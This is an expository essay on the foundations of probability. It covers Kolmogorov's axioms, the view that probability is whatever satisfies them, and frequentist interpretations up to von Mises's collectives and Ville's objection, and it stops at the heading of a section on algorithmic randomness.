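# Probability as a Set of Axioms: Frequentist, Bayesian and Quantum Interpretations

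## Kolmogorov's axioms and what it means to interpret them

Probability theory assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as a die landing on six or a radium atom decaying within a year, and gives rules for computing some of these numbers from others. Most mathematicians derive the rules from a short list of axioms that the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. There is no agreement, however, on what the numbers are. On the frequency interpretation, the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it occurs. Bayesians take a probability to be a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. Quantum physics complicates the question because physicists compute its probabilities with a calculus that differs from Kolmogorov's.

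One response to the disagreement is that it doesn't need to be settled, because probability is whatever satisfies the axioms, and both frequencies and degrees of belief satisfy them. Judging this response requires knowing what the axioms are and what it takes for something to satisfy them.

### From equally likely cases to axioms

For two hundred years, mathematicians used a definition of probability instead of axioms. They defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace this definition to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham de Moivre in 1718. With it, de Moivre could prove the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities by counting cases.

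The weak spot was the phrase "equally likely". Krengel (2025), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"*, gives an example from a 1912 textbook by the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. An urn holds balls of four colours in unknown proportions. Markov set the probability of drawing the first colour at 1/4, since all four colours are equally possible. Suppose someone then reveals that the colours are numbered from rarest to most common. Markov held that one should now make no assumption about the probabilities, so he would give up a definite value on learning more about the urn. According to Krengel, Markov conflated uncertainty about which ball will be drawn with uncertainty about what the urn contains.

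In his 1900 Paris lecture, *Mathematical Problems*, David Hilbert called for an axiomatic treatment of the physical sciences that rely on mathematics, and placed probability and mechanics first among them. His model was geometry, where he had come to treat axioms as the starting points of a theory rather than as self-evident truths. Krengel argues that the suggestion about probability came from Georg Bohlmann, a Göttingen lecturer in actuarial mathematics, whose improved axioms of 1908 anticipate part of Kolmogorov's work.

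Other attempts followed, and Kolmogorov's monograph owed more to earlier work than students tend to assume. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet held that all the ingredients had been available since 1909, when Émile Borel introduced a new kind of additivity into probability. In Fréchet's view, Kolmogorov's achievement was to collect them and take responsibility for saying that nothing more was needed. Shafer and Vovk agree that the book was a synthesis. Physicists had already developed a different theory by the time Kolmogorov's book appeared. Heisenberg, Born, Jordan, Dirac and von Neumann worked out the essentials of quantum probability between 1925 and the early 1930s, as Falcó and Matthies (2026) point out in *Vistas of Algebraic Probability, Quantum Computation and Information*.

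### The axioms

Kolmogorov's axioms start from a set Ω (omega) of possible outcomes. For one throw of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a subset of Ω, and it occurs when the actual outcome belongs to that subset. For example, the event "even" is {2, 4, 6}. The event "A or B" contains every outcome in at least one of the two, "A and B" contains the outcomes they share, and "not A" contains the rest of Ω. The collection of events must include Ω and every set these operations produce from its members. Mathematicians call such a collection a field or an algebra. Two events are mutually exclusive if they share no outcome.

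A probability function P then assigns a number to every event in the collection, subject to three axioms:

1. Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. Normalisation: P(Ω) = 1.
3. Finite additivity: if A and B are mutually exclusive, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The outcomes, the collection of events and the function P together make up a probability space. In *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950, the English translation of his 1933 monograph), Kolmogorov states the same content in five axioms because he counts the conditions on the collection of events separately.

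Several familiar rules follow directly from the axioms. The probability of "not A" is 1 − P(A), and the impossible event, which contains no outcomes, has probability 0. If A and B overlap, adding their probabilities counts the shared outcomes twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). For example, if each face of the die has probability 1/6, then "even" has probability 3/6, and "odd or less than 4" has probability 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, where 2/6 is the probability of the shared faces, 1 and 3.

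The axioms do not determine the value 1/6. Any six non-negative numbers that sum to 1 satisfy them, so a loaded die that shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time also gives a valid probability space. Kolmogorov remarked that the system is consistent but deliberately incomplete, since different problems call for different assignments. Durham University's *Interpretations of probability*, a chapter of lecture notes, likewise describes the axioms as a framework that leaves plenty of room to choose a model.

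Finite additivity covers two events, and by repetition any finite number of them. Many problems involve infinitely many. Toss a fair coin until it first lands heads: this may happen on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Countable additivity extends the addition rule to such a list. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are mutually exclusive, then

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

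The probability that the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. For the rule to apply generally, the collection of events must also contain the "or" of any such infinite list, and it is then called a sigma-algebra.

Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, proves that if P is only finitely additive, it can give an event probability 0 on every trial and still give probability 1 to the event happening eventually in an infinite series of trials. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probability that the event ever happens cannot exceed 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0.

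Kolmogorov stated the axiom in an equivalent form. If each event in a sequence is contained in the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities tend to 0. He acknowledged that it is almost impossible to say what the axiom means in experience, because any process that people can observe yields only finitely many events. He adopted it "arbitrarily", because researchers had found it expedient. Some interpretations of probability do without it.

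### Conditional probability and independence

The conditional probability of A given B is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

For the fair die, the probability of a 1 given that the result is odd is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. The formula discards the outcomes outside B and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. For a fixed B, the conditional probabilities also satisfy the axioms, so every theorem about probabilities holds for them.

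Two events are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If P(B) is above 0, this is equivalent to P(A | B) = P(A), so learning that B occurred does not change the probability of A. On the fair die, "even" and "less than 5" are independent, because 1/2 × 4/6 = 1/3, which is the probability of {2, 4}. On the loaded die, they are not independent, because 7/10 × 4/10 = 0.28, while the probability of {2, 4} is 0.2. Whether two events are independent therefore depends on the probabilities assigned as well as on the events.

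Three or more events may not be independent even if every pair of them is. Kolmogorov repeats an example by Sergei Bernstein, with four equally likely outcomes, numbered 1 to 4, and the events {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Each event has probability 1/2 and each pair occurs together with probability 1/4, as independence requires. But all three also occur together with probability 1/4, where independence would give 1/8. Kolmogorov thought that independence gave probability theory its own character. Without it, the subject is a special case of measure theory, the general mathematics of length, area and volume.

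The law of total probability rebuilds the probability of an event from separate cases. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be mutually exclusive events that between them cover Ω, each with positive probability. Then for any event X,

P(X) = P(A₁) P(X | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) P(X | Aₙ).

The proof splits X into the parts that lie in A₁, A₂ and so on, adds their probabilities by the third axiom, and rewrites each probability with the ratio formula. For the fair die, X could be "less than 4", with "odd" and "even" as the cases. Two of the three odd faces are below 4, and one of the three even faces is, so P(X) = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. Dividing one term of the sum by the whole sum gives Bayes's theorem, which relates the probability of a case given X to the probability of X given that case. The probability that the face is odd, given that it is less than 4, is (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

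### What the law of large numbers proves

The mathematics alone does not tie probability to frequency, although the weak law of large numbers can make it seem to. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) traces the theorem from Bernoulli's version of 1713 to its final forms in the 1930s.

Suppose an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, and let m be the number of trials on which it occurs. The frequency m/n then has mean p and variance (its average squared distance from the mean) p(1 − p)/n. An inequality due to Chebyshev limits the probability that any quantity strays far from its mean, and for the frequency it yields, for every ε > 0,

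P(|m/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks to 0, which gives the weak law. For instance, in 10,000 throws of a fair die, the probability that the share of even results differs from 1/2 by 0.05 or more is at most 1/100.

The left-hand side of the inequality is itself a probability. Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) stress that the probability of a gap between m/n and p vanishes as the number of trials grows, but the gap itself may remain. A fair die can land even 10,000 times in a row, although the theorem gives that result a minute probability. Defining p as the value that frequencies approach, and citing the weak law as the reason they approach it, is therefore circular, because the law already uses the concept of probability. Defining p as the expected frequency is also circular, since an expected value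 is an average weighted by probabilities.

Applying the theorem to actual dice requires a further assumption, and Kolmogorov supplied two. His Principle A is that over many repetitions one can be practically certain of a frequency close to P(A). His Principle B is that an event of very small probability will practically certainly not happen on a single trial. Many earlier writers had relied on Principle B alone, now often called Cournot's principle after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Principle A can be derived from Principle B by treating the 10,000 throws as one large experiment. The weak law implies that a frequency far from P(A) has a small probability, so by Principle B it will practically certainly not occur. Vovk points out that this derivation works only if Principle B applies to the combined experiment and the trials are independent. One must also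 choose the event in advance, because every particular sequence of 10,000 results is extremely improbable and one of them is bound to occur. Neither principle is a theorem, and the axioms do not define "practically certain".

### Interpreting a formal system

Interpreting a formal system means giving its symbols meanings that make its axioms true statements about some subject. Kolmogorov followed Hilbert's approach to geometry. The mathematics does not depend on what the elements of Ω represent, and the theory admits, in his words, "an unlimited number of concrete interpretations", some of which have nothing to do with chance.

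The mass of a loaf of bread satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms. Let Ω be the loaf, let the events be its parts, and let P be a part's share of the total mass. No part has negative mass, the whole loaf has share 1, and the shares of separate parts add. The ratio formula for conditional probability also applies, with P(crust | left half) being the share of the left half's mass that is crust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) observes that mass, length, area and volume all satisfy the axioms once the total is scaled to 1, and that nobody seriously regards them as interpretations of probability. That judgement must rest on something besides the axioms.

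In *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon (1967) gives three criteria for an interpretation of probability. It must be admissible, meaning that the axioms are true under it. It must make probabilities ascertainable, meaning that there is, at least in principle, some method of finding their values. And it must be applicable, meaning that probability should be usable as what Bishop Butler called "the very guide of life".

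The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that admissibility would disqualify several leading interpretations if it required countable additivity, and the entry favors keeping an interpretation that does well on the other two criteria over rejecting it for that reason. The loaf meets the criteria of admissibility and ascertainability, since bread can be weighed. It fails on applicability, which the entry divides into several requirements. An interpretation should make clear why more probable events generally happen more often, how probabilities constrain a rational person's beliefs and decisions, and what role they play in sciences such as statistical mechanics. It should also allow values between 0 and 1, because a function that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one satisfies the axioms but is useless as a measure of uncertainty.

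Philosophers usually distinguish three concepts that an interpretation might be trying to capture:

- **Evidential support** is the degree to which evidence favours a claim, whoever is considering it. Seismological data may make a major earthquake in California probable this decade.
- **Personal confidence** is how strongly a particular person believes something, for instance that it will rain this week. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence.
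- **Physical chance** belongs to a set-up in the world, whatever anyone thinks about it. A given radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years, and would have been just as likely to if nobody had ever heard of radium.

The borders between these concepts are not sharp, since evidence and known chances both bear on how confident a person ought to be. Some philosophers hold that one of the concepts is basic and the others reduce to it, and some think at least one of them makes no sense. Most still take Kolmogorov's axioms as common ground. Humphreys (1998) disagrees in *Probability, interpretations of*, arguing that each approach has its own subject matter, and that the structure of that subject matter determines which calculus is right for it. On that view, showing that the axioms hold for evidence, confidence or chance takes a separate argument in each case.

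## The view that probability is whatever satisfies the axioms

The axiomatic view, that probability is whatever satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, treats frequencies and degrees of belief as two applications of the same mathematics.

In the short blog post *What is probability?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) defends this view. He calls probability a mathematical concept and compares it with the straight line in Euclidean geometry. One could define a line as the edge of a perfectly straight piece of metal or as the space that a taut thread occupies, but geometry does not depend on metal or thread, and real edges and threads are only roughly straight. Gelman thinks that bets and long-run frequencies are likewise useful but inexact examples of probability. Frequencies drift over time, the odds worth accepting depend on what the other party knows, and real uncertainty includes possibilities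 that nobody has thought of. He objects to books and articles that present one of these examples as the single correct foundation.

The view can appeal to people on both sides of the dispute. One commenter on the post, writing as a frequentist, agreed that anything obeying the axioms is a probability, and that Bayesian and frequentist probabilities typically both qualify. The commenter still wanted people to say which kind they mean. A statement about acceptable bets differs from one about frequencies in a hypothetical series, even if the number is the same.

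### "Models" in place of "is"

*(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the dispute to the word "is". If probability is frequency, and probability is also degree of belief, then frequency is degree of belief. That is false, so it seems one side must be wrong. The post proposes replacing "is" with "models". A theory models every subject for which it has a true interpretation, and it can model two things that are not identical.

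A reader of the post offered a comparison from physics, given here with corrected constants. Nobody argues about whether the formula 4.9x² is really about distance or energy. It gives the distance in metres that an object near the Earth's surface falls from rest in x seconds, ignoring air resistance, and also the kinetic energy in joules of a 9.8-kilogram object moving at x metres per second.

Counting is enough to show that frequencies in a finite series satisfy the axioms. For belief, the post claims only that the theory models *rational* degrees of belief, a standard that an actual person may fail to meet. It concedes that this is harder to show. Dutch-book arguments give the claim some intuitive support, according to the post, but work remains. These arguments concern sets of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money however things turn out.

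### The coin of unknown bias

The post illustrates its proposal with a frequentist and a Bayesian in a bar. The bartender says he has a biased coin, without saying which way it is biased, and asks for the probability that the first flip will land heads. The frequentist answers that a biased coin has a chance of heads other than 50 percent, so they know only that the probability is not 1/2. The Bayesian answers that it is exactly 1/2, because nothing they know favours heads over tails.

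According to the post, both are right because they are answering different questions. The frequentist is describing how often the coin would land heads in an endless series of flips, while the Bayesian is describing how strongly one should believe that the first flip will be heads. The post compares them to two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one is there, when one means vibrations in the air and the other means the experience of hearing.

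Adding some numbers shows that the two answers are compatible. Suppose the bartender reveals that the coin lands on its favoured side 70 percent of the time. The long-run share of heads is then either 0.7 or 0.3. For someone who considers these equally likely, the law of total probability gives

P(heads on the first flip) = 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5.

A person can therefore have a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads while being certain that the long-run frequency is not 1/2. Evidence can also change the credence without changing the coin's long-run frequency. If the first flip lands heads, Bayes's theorem raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. The credence that the second flip will land heads becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

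All of these numbers fit in a single probability space, which supports the axiomatic view. But the axioms don't determine the starting values. The 70 percent came from the bartender, and the even split between the two biases came from a judgement of symmetry. Replacing "is" with "models" doesn't remove every disagreement either. A strict frequentist may still deny that the axioms apply to beliefs about a single flip, which another commenter identified as the only real error a frequentist could be making. The post favours the Bayesian view and treats the dispute as really about statistical method.

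### Probabilities without an interpretation

Two philosophers have argued that the probabilities in scientific theories need no analysis in terms of anything else. Schwarz (2017), in *No interpretation of probability*, argues that when a physical theory gives a tritium atom a probability of 0.5 of decaying within 12 years, the number stands for nothing. The theory contains a probability function to capture a noisy pattern, and the function can do this without an interpretation. If the number were instead the share of tritium atoms that decay in that time, it could never differ from the actual frequency, yet scientists allow such differences. If it meant that rational people should be 50 percent confident of the decay, physics would have established a norm of reasoning, and anyone who doubted that such norms exist would have to doubt the laws of nuclear decay.

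Schwarz considers a series of a million coin tosses in no apparent order, about 80 percent of them heads. A complete list of the results would be unwieldy and reveal no pattern. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss, independently of the other tosses, is short and captures the pattern well. It also gives a positive probability to 1,000 tails in a row, which never occurs in the series, so its probabilities aren't just a record of frequencies.

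Schwarz holds that the model's probabilities are neither true nor false. A scientist who accepts the model believes that it strikes a good balance between simplicity, strength (how much it covers) and fit with actual events, and this belief can be mistaken. If only 70 percent of the tosses had landed heads, the model would have given that result a probability of about 10⁻¹²²³⁶, while an equally simple model with 0.7 in place of 0.8 would have given it about 0.0009. The 0.8 model would also be a poor choice if the series were four heads and a tail repeated 200,000 times. It would get the share of heads exactly right, but a single line could describe the whole series.

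Accepting the model affects both what frequencies a person should expect and what they should believe about single tosses. They should expect an irregular series with about 80 percent heads, and should be about 80 percent confident that toss 512 lands heads, even after learning that toss 511 landed tails. Schwarz admits that nobody has found fully satisfactory measures of simplicity, strength and fit. The proposal also leaves open what probability means in everyday speech or in statistics.

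In *Evolutionary Theory and the Reality of Macro Probabilities*, Sober also declines to analyse probability, but whereas Schwarz thinks that P names no quantity, Sober thinks that it names a real one that doesn't reduce to anything else. He calls this a "no-theory theory". Probability doesn't reduce to actual frequency, for example, because a fair coin may be tossed an odd number of times before someone destroys it, in which case the share of heads cannot be 1/2. Imagining an infinite series of tosses doesn't help, because a fair coin could land heads every time, although the probability of this is 0.

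Sober compares probability with mass. Philosophers have given up trying to define mass in terms of observations, but they still regard it as objective. One reason they regard it as objective is that different people using different procedures get nearly the same value, which suggests that something in the object is responsible. Sober treats frequencies as evidence about probabilities, just as measurements are evidence about mass. This position demands more than the axiomatic view, because a quantity could satisfy the axioms without explaining anyone's measurements.

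### Mass, volume and truth

An obvious objection to the axiomatic view is that it counts too many things as probabilities, such as the shares of a loaf's mass or volume. The LessWrong post raises this objection by asking why nobody defends "volumeism" alongside frequentism and Bayesianism, and answers that volume offers no obvious way of handling uncertainty. A defender of the axiomatic view can therefore accept that probability theory models volume, and add that people reserve the word "probability" for applications that involve uncertainty. That restriction is reasonable, but it isn't part of the axioms.

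In some theories, volumes serve as probabilities. Statistical mechanics represents the possible states of a gas or a cup of coffee as points in a space, each specifying the position and momentum of every particle. The theory sets the probability that the system is in a given region of this space equal to the region's share of the total volume. Schwarz points out that this cannot be a definition of probability, because the theory's probabilistic predictions would then be true by definition, and the theory is supposed to explain why ice cubes melt. Some philosophers have proposed replacing ordinary volume with a measure that gives less weight to systems moving from high entropy (roughly, disorder) to low entropy, to get the right predictions. Both measures satisfy the axioms, so the choice between them has to rest on how physical systems behave.

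The defender has a better reply to the case of the truth function, which gives 1 to true sentences and 0 to false ones. Once a die has landed on four, this function gives 1 to "even" and 0 to "odd", which are the credences of anyone who has seen the result. Sober describes a view, going back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, on which 0 and 1 are the only objective probabilities if the laws of nature are deterministic. The truth function is therefore an extreme case that a theory of probability has good reason to include. The axiomatic view doesn't require P always to mean truth, which would rule out every value between 0 and 1.

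### Missing numbers and separate subjects

The loaded die illustrates another objection, that the axioms leave almost every particular probability open. One can extend Gelman's comparison and answer that geometry doesn't determine the length of a particular table either, which is no defect in geometry. Although this answer successfully defends the mathematics, people agree on how to measure a table but not on how to measure a probability. A frequentist looks at the results of a long series of trials, while a subjective Bayesian may ask what odds a person would accept. These methods give different numbers for the bartender's coin.

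The replies so far assume that a single set of axioms fits every application, which Humphreys denies. The comments on Gelman's post lend his objection some support. The ratio formula defines P(y | H), the probability of data y given hypothesis H, only if H has a probability. Many frequentists refuse to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and some therefore deny that P(y | H) is a conditional probability. Gelman uses it anyway, treating conditional probability as basic and deriving P(y and H) from it.

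One commenter asked how this fitted with the claim that probabilities are whatever follows Kolmogorov's axioms, given that rival axiom systems do start from conditional probability. Another suggested that "Kolmogorov axioms" was shorthand for "some acceptable axiomatic treatment". This makes the axiomatic view more flexible but vaguer, because something other than the axioms has to determine which treatments are acceptable. Requiring them to suit the subject at hand would concede much of Humphreys's argument.

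A defender could instead keep Kolmogorov's axioms even if the subject turns out not to follow them. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author argues that if rational belief turned out not to follow probability theory, we should conclude that belief isn't like probability and leave the theory alone. This protects the definition from any counterexample, but it doesn't show that the axioms hold for belief or anything else, so the separate arguments Humphreys asks for are still necessary.

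### Kolmogorov's rules of application

Kolmogorov linked the axioms to experience in a two-page section on experiments. He begins with a set of conditions that someone can repeat any number of times. His example is tossing a coin twice, with the possible outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT. Under certain further conditions, which he chose not to discuss, an event A has a number P(A) that obeys two rules, Principle A about long-run frequencies and Principle B about very small probabilities.

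He then used frequencies to justify the axioms. Suppose an event occurs m times in n trials. The frequency m/n is never negative, and for the certain event it is always 1, because m equals n. If A and B cannot both happen, the number of trials on which one or the other occurs is the sum of their separate counts, m₁ + m₂. Dividing by n gives

m/n = m₁/n + m₂/n.

Since P is supposed to be close to these frequencies, Kolmogorov thought it appropriate to require the same of P. Vovk considers this the most convincing explanation of why Kolmogorov included Principle A when Principle B might have been enough. Principle A gave him a way to measure probabilities and a reason for the axioms. This reasoning supports the axioms for finitely many events but not countable additivity.

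Principle B is now called Cournot's principle, after Cournot, who argued in 1843 that a heavy cone balancing on its tip is mathematically possible but physically impossible, because the probability is vanishingly small. He thought that probability theory has content about the world only if we treat such events as impossible. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, find the clearest statement of this idea in the work of the French mathematician Paul Lévy in the 1920s. Lévy thought that equally likely cases were enough to found the mathematics, but that probabilities based on them alone were merely subjective. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) summarizes Lévy's thesis as the claim that only Cournot's principle connects probability to reality.

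How small a probability must be to be neglected is a matter of judgement. Émile Borel proposed neglecting a probability of 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. The probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss falls below these limits after 20, 50 and 167 tosses respectively.

In a weaker form of the principle, very improbable events happen only rarely over many trials. Together with the law of large numbers, this implies that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. It doesn't imply that the frequency in a particular series is close, because that series might be an exception. Kolmogorov's version, which applies to a single trial, does allow this conclusion, but it is easier to attack. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries objected that the law of large numbers only shows a large deviation to be as unlikely as some other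 unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, which in his view doesn't settle what will actually happen.

Kolmogorov himself conceded that the axioms alone are not enough to explain what probability is. In a 1939 letter, he agreed with Maurice Fréchet that an analysis of "its real meaning" should accompany the formal axiomatization. According to Shafer and Vovk, he thought the mathematics also applied to areas and volumes, which are not probabilities. He also denied that every uncertain event has a probability. In a 1951 encyclopedia article, he called the existence of a definite probability a hypothesis that one must verify or justify in each case. In *External observer reflections on QBism*, Khrennikov (2015), whom Kolmogorov influenced as a student, recalls that Kolmogorov always emphasized that probability is objective and statistical.

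The idea that the axioms need no interpretation came more from Kolmogorov's readers than from Kolmogorov himself. In 1939, the philosopher Ernest Nagel treated Kolmogorov's work as pure mathematics and listed nine possible interpretations without mentioning Kolmogorov's own. In a 1941 debate, the American mathematician Joseph Doob declined to explain what probability statements mean, leaving that to the people who use them. By 1963, Kolmogorov was complaining that the axioms had been so successful mathematically that many mathematicians had lost interest in how to apply the theory.

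Gelman could accept most of this, since he says that real-world models matter when people apply probability. The axiomatic view is a sound account of the mathematical concept, but it doesn't follow that the dispute over interpretation is empty, because people who accept both the axioms and Cournot's principle may still disagree about what they have accepted. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that all probabilities are degrees of belief, agreed that one should act as if a very improbable event will not happen. But he considered this a tautology, because giving an event a tiny probability already means being almost sure that it won't happen, whereas Cournot had meant it as a prediction about the physical world.

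## Probability as frequency

On the frequency interpretation, probabilities are frequencies, whereas under Cournot's principle frequencies are only a guide to probabilities. The simplest version of the interpretation, finite frequentism, defines the probability of an event as the share of actual trials in which it occurs. The English logician John Venn developed this version in the nineteenth century.

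### Shares of a finite series

Suppose ten throws of a die give 2, 6, 3, 3, 1, 6, 4, 5, 2 and 6. "Six" then has frequency 3/10, "two" has 2/10, and "six or two" has 5/10. As Kolmogorov observed, such frequencies satisfy all three finite axioms. The ratio formula for conditional probability also holds. Six of the throws were even and three of those were sixes, so the frequency of sixes among the even throws is 3/6, which equals 3/10 divided by 6/10. Countable additivity holds trivially, because ten throws produce at most ten different results, so at most ten events in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events have a frequency above 0.

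Finite frequentism therefore satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms and makes probabilities easy to find by counting, but the values it gives are a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a coin nobody ever tosses would have no probability of landing heads, although a coin nobody measures still has a diameter. After a single toss, the probability of heads would be either 0 or 1, however the coin was weighted. More generally, n tosses allow only multiples of 1/n, so Sober's fair coin, tossed an odd number of times, is a counterexample because its probability of heads cannot be 1/2. This restriction also rules out irrational probabilities, which physical theories use freely.

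More tosses narrow the gaps between possible frequencies but do not solve the problem. A fair coin has a probability of only about 0.0008 of landing heads exactly 500,000 times in a million tosses, so finite frequentism would classify nearly every fair coin as slightly biased. It would also assign probability 1 to whatever sequence came up in a thousand tosses if they were treated as a single trial of a thousand-toss experiment.

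Under finite frequentism, some ratios also count as probabilities when they don't seem to be. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a class of four objects: its author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author has a probability of 1/2 of being less than seven feet tall.

Some of these consequences are easier to accept than others. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) argues for admitting only rational probabilities, and its framework is compatible in principle with finite frequentism. But the argument for rational probabilities doesn't solve the problem of the coin that someone tosses only once.

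### Limits of endless series

The usual remedy is to imagine the trials going on forever. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes the construction. Take the frequency of heads in the first n tosses, let n grow, and if the frequency approaches a number p, call p the probability of heads. In symbols,

P(A) = lim m/n as n → ∞,

where m is the number of times A occurs in the first n trials. This means that for any margin, however small, there is a trial after which the frequency stays within that margin of p. A limit can be irrational, and no finite run of luck affects it.

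Where the limits exist, they obey the three finite axioms, because the limit of a sum of two frequencies is the sum of their limits. However, they can violate countable additivity. Suppose trial 1 produces the number 1, trial 2 the number 2, and so on. After n trials, the number 7 has occurred at most once, so its frequency is at most 1/n, which tends to 0. The same is true of every other number, and would be true in any order as long as each number appeared only once. Yet the event "some whole number" occurs on every trial, so its frequency is 1, whereas countable additivity would make it 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0.

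Another construction shows that two events can each have a limiting frequency while their conjunction has none. Let A occur on the even-numbered trials. Divide the trials into blocks of length 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In blocks 1, 3, 5, …, let B occur on the even-numbered trials, and in blocks 2, 4, 6, …, on the odd-numbered ones. Each event occurs exactly once in every successive pair of trials, so both have a limiting frequency of 1/2. But they occur together only in blocks 1, 3, 5, …:

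| End of block | Trials so far | "A and B" so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 0.357 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 62 | 21 | 0.339 |
| 6 | 126 | 21 | 0.167 |

Every block is longer than all the earlier ones put together, so the frequency never settles but keeps falling to 1/6 and climbing back to just above 1/3. Neither "A or B" nor A given B has a limiting frequency either. Kolmogorov's axioms require any collection that contains A and B to contain "A and B", so the events with limiting frequencies don't form a probability space. The encyclopedia entry cites de Finetti for both failures.

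A limiting frequency also depends on the order of the trials. The limiting frequency of even numbers among the whole numbers is 1/2 in the usual order, but 1/4 in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4, …, although both lists contain the same numbers. A limiting frequency of 0 also doesn't mean that an event never happens. If a coin lands heads only on trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it lands heads infinitely often, but just 1,000 times in the first million tosses, and the frequency of heads tends to 0.

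### Collectives and place selections

Most of these sequences don't look anything like the results of a game of chance. In 1919, the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed restricting probability to sequences that do, which he called collectives. A collective satisfies two axioms. Every outcome has a limiting frequency, and that frequency stays the same in any infinite subsequence picked out by a place selection. A place selection is a rule for including or excluding each trial based only on its position and the results before it.

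The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, … satisfies the axiom about limits but not the one about place selections, because the rule "include every trial that follows a tail" selects only heads. The alternating blocks fail too, because selecting the even-numbered trials raises the frequency of A from 1/2 to 1. The idea behind the place-selection axiom comes from gambling. *Randomness* explains that a gambler who always stakes the same amount cannot make more in the long run by following a system than by betting at random.

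Von Mises did not specify which rules to allow, and he could not have allowed all of them. If a sequence contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, one of the possible rules selects exactly the trials that land heads, even though nobody could have known to choose it. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) credits this objection to Erich Kamke and describes two replies. Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable set of rules, meaning any set whose members can be listed. Alonzo Church suggested allowing the rules that an algorithm can carry out. There are only countably many algorithms, so Wald's theorem covers Church's proposal, and von Mises was satisfied.

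### Ville's objection

In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville showed that collectives can still be too regular. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, state the result for sequences of 0s and 1s. Given any countable set of place selections, there is a sequence in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence those selections produce, yet the running count of 1s never exceeds that of 0s. If a fair coin were tossed forever, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, we would expect the 1s to lead at some point.

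For a finite set of rules, the construction chooses each digit according to which rules select its position. If that exact combination of rules has come up an even number of times before, the digit is 0. Otherwise it is 1. With the two rules "select every trial" and "select every trial that follows a 0", this gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …. Half the digits are 1s, and so are half the digits that follow a 0. Each 1 is paired with its own earlier 0, so the 1s never outnumber the 0s. The sequence is obviously not random, but neither rule can be used to show this. With infinitely many rules, each combination might occur only once, and every digit would then be 0, so the full proof has to control how soon new rules enter the combinations.

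Such sequences violate the law of the iterated logarithm. Under this law, for any fixed c below 1, the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin will, with probability 1, exceed n/2 by more than c√(n ln ln n / 2) for infinitely many n. In Ville's sequence, the 1s never outnumber the 0s. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) concludes that von Mises's definition, even with Church's rules, admits too many sequences. Ville put the point in terms of gambling. As Shafer and Vovk explain, gamblers can't beat a collective by only choosing when to bet, but they may beat it by also varying the stake and the outcome they bet on. Even a gambler who bets one unit on 0 every time will never be behind on Ville's sequence, although the average gain per bet tends to 0.

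It is less clear how much this damages the frequency interpretation. *Randomness* (2015) observes that the set of such sequences has measure zero, so they are not a problem in Kolmogorov's theory, where a fair coin produces one of them with probability 0. But von Mises couldn't dismiss them for this reason, because he wanted to define probability in terms of sequences, and the argument already assumes a probability over sequences.

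### Algorithmic randomness

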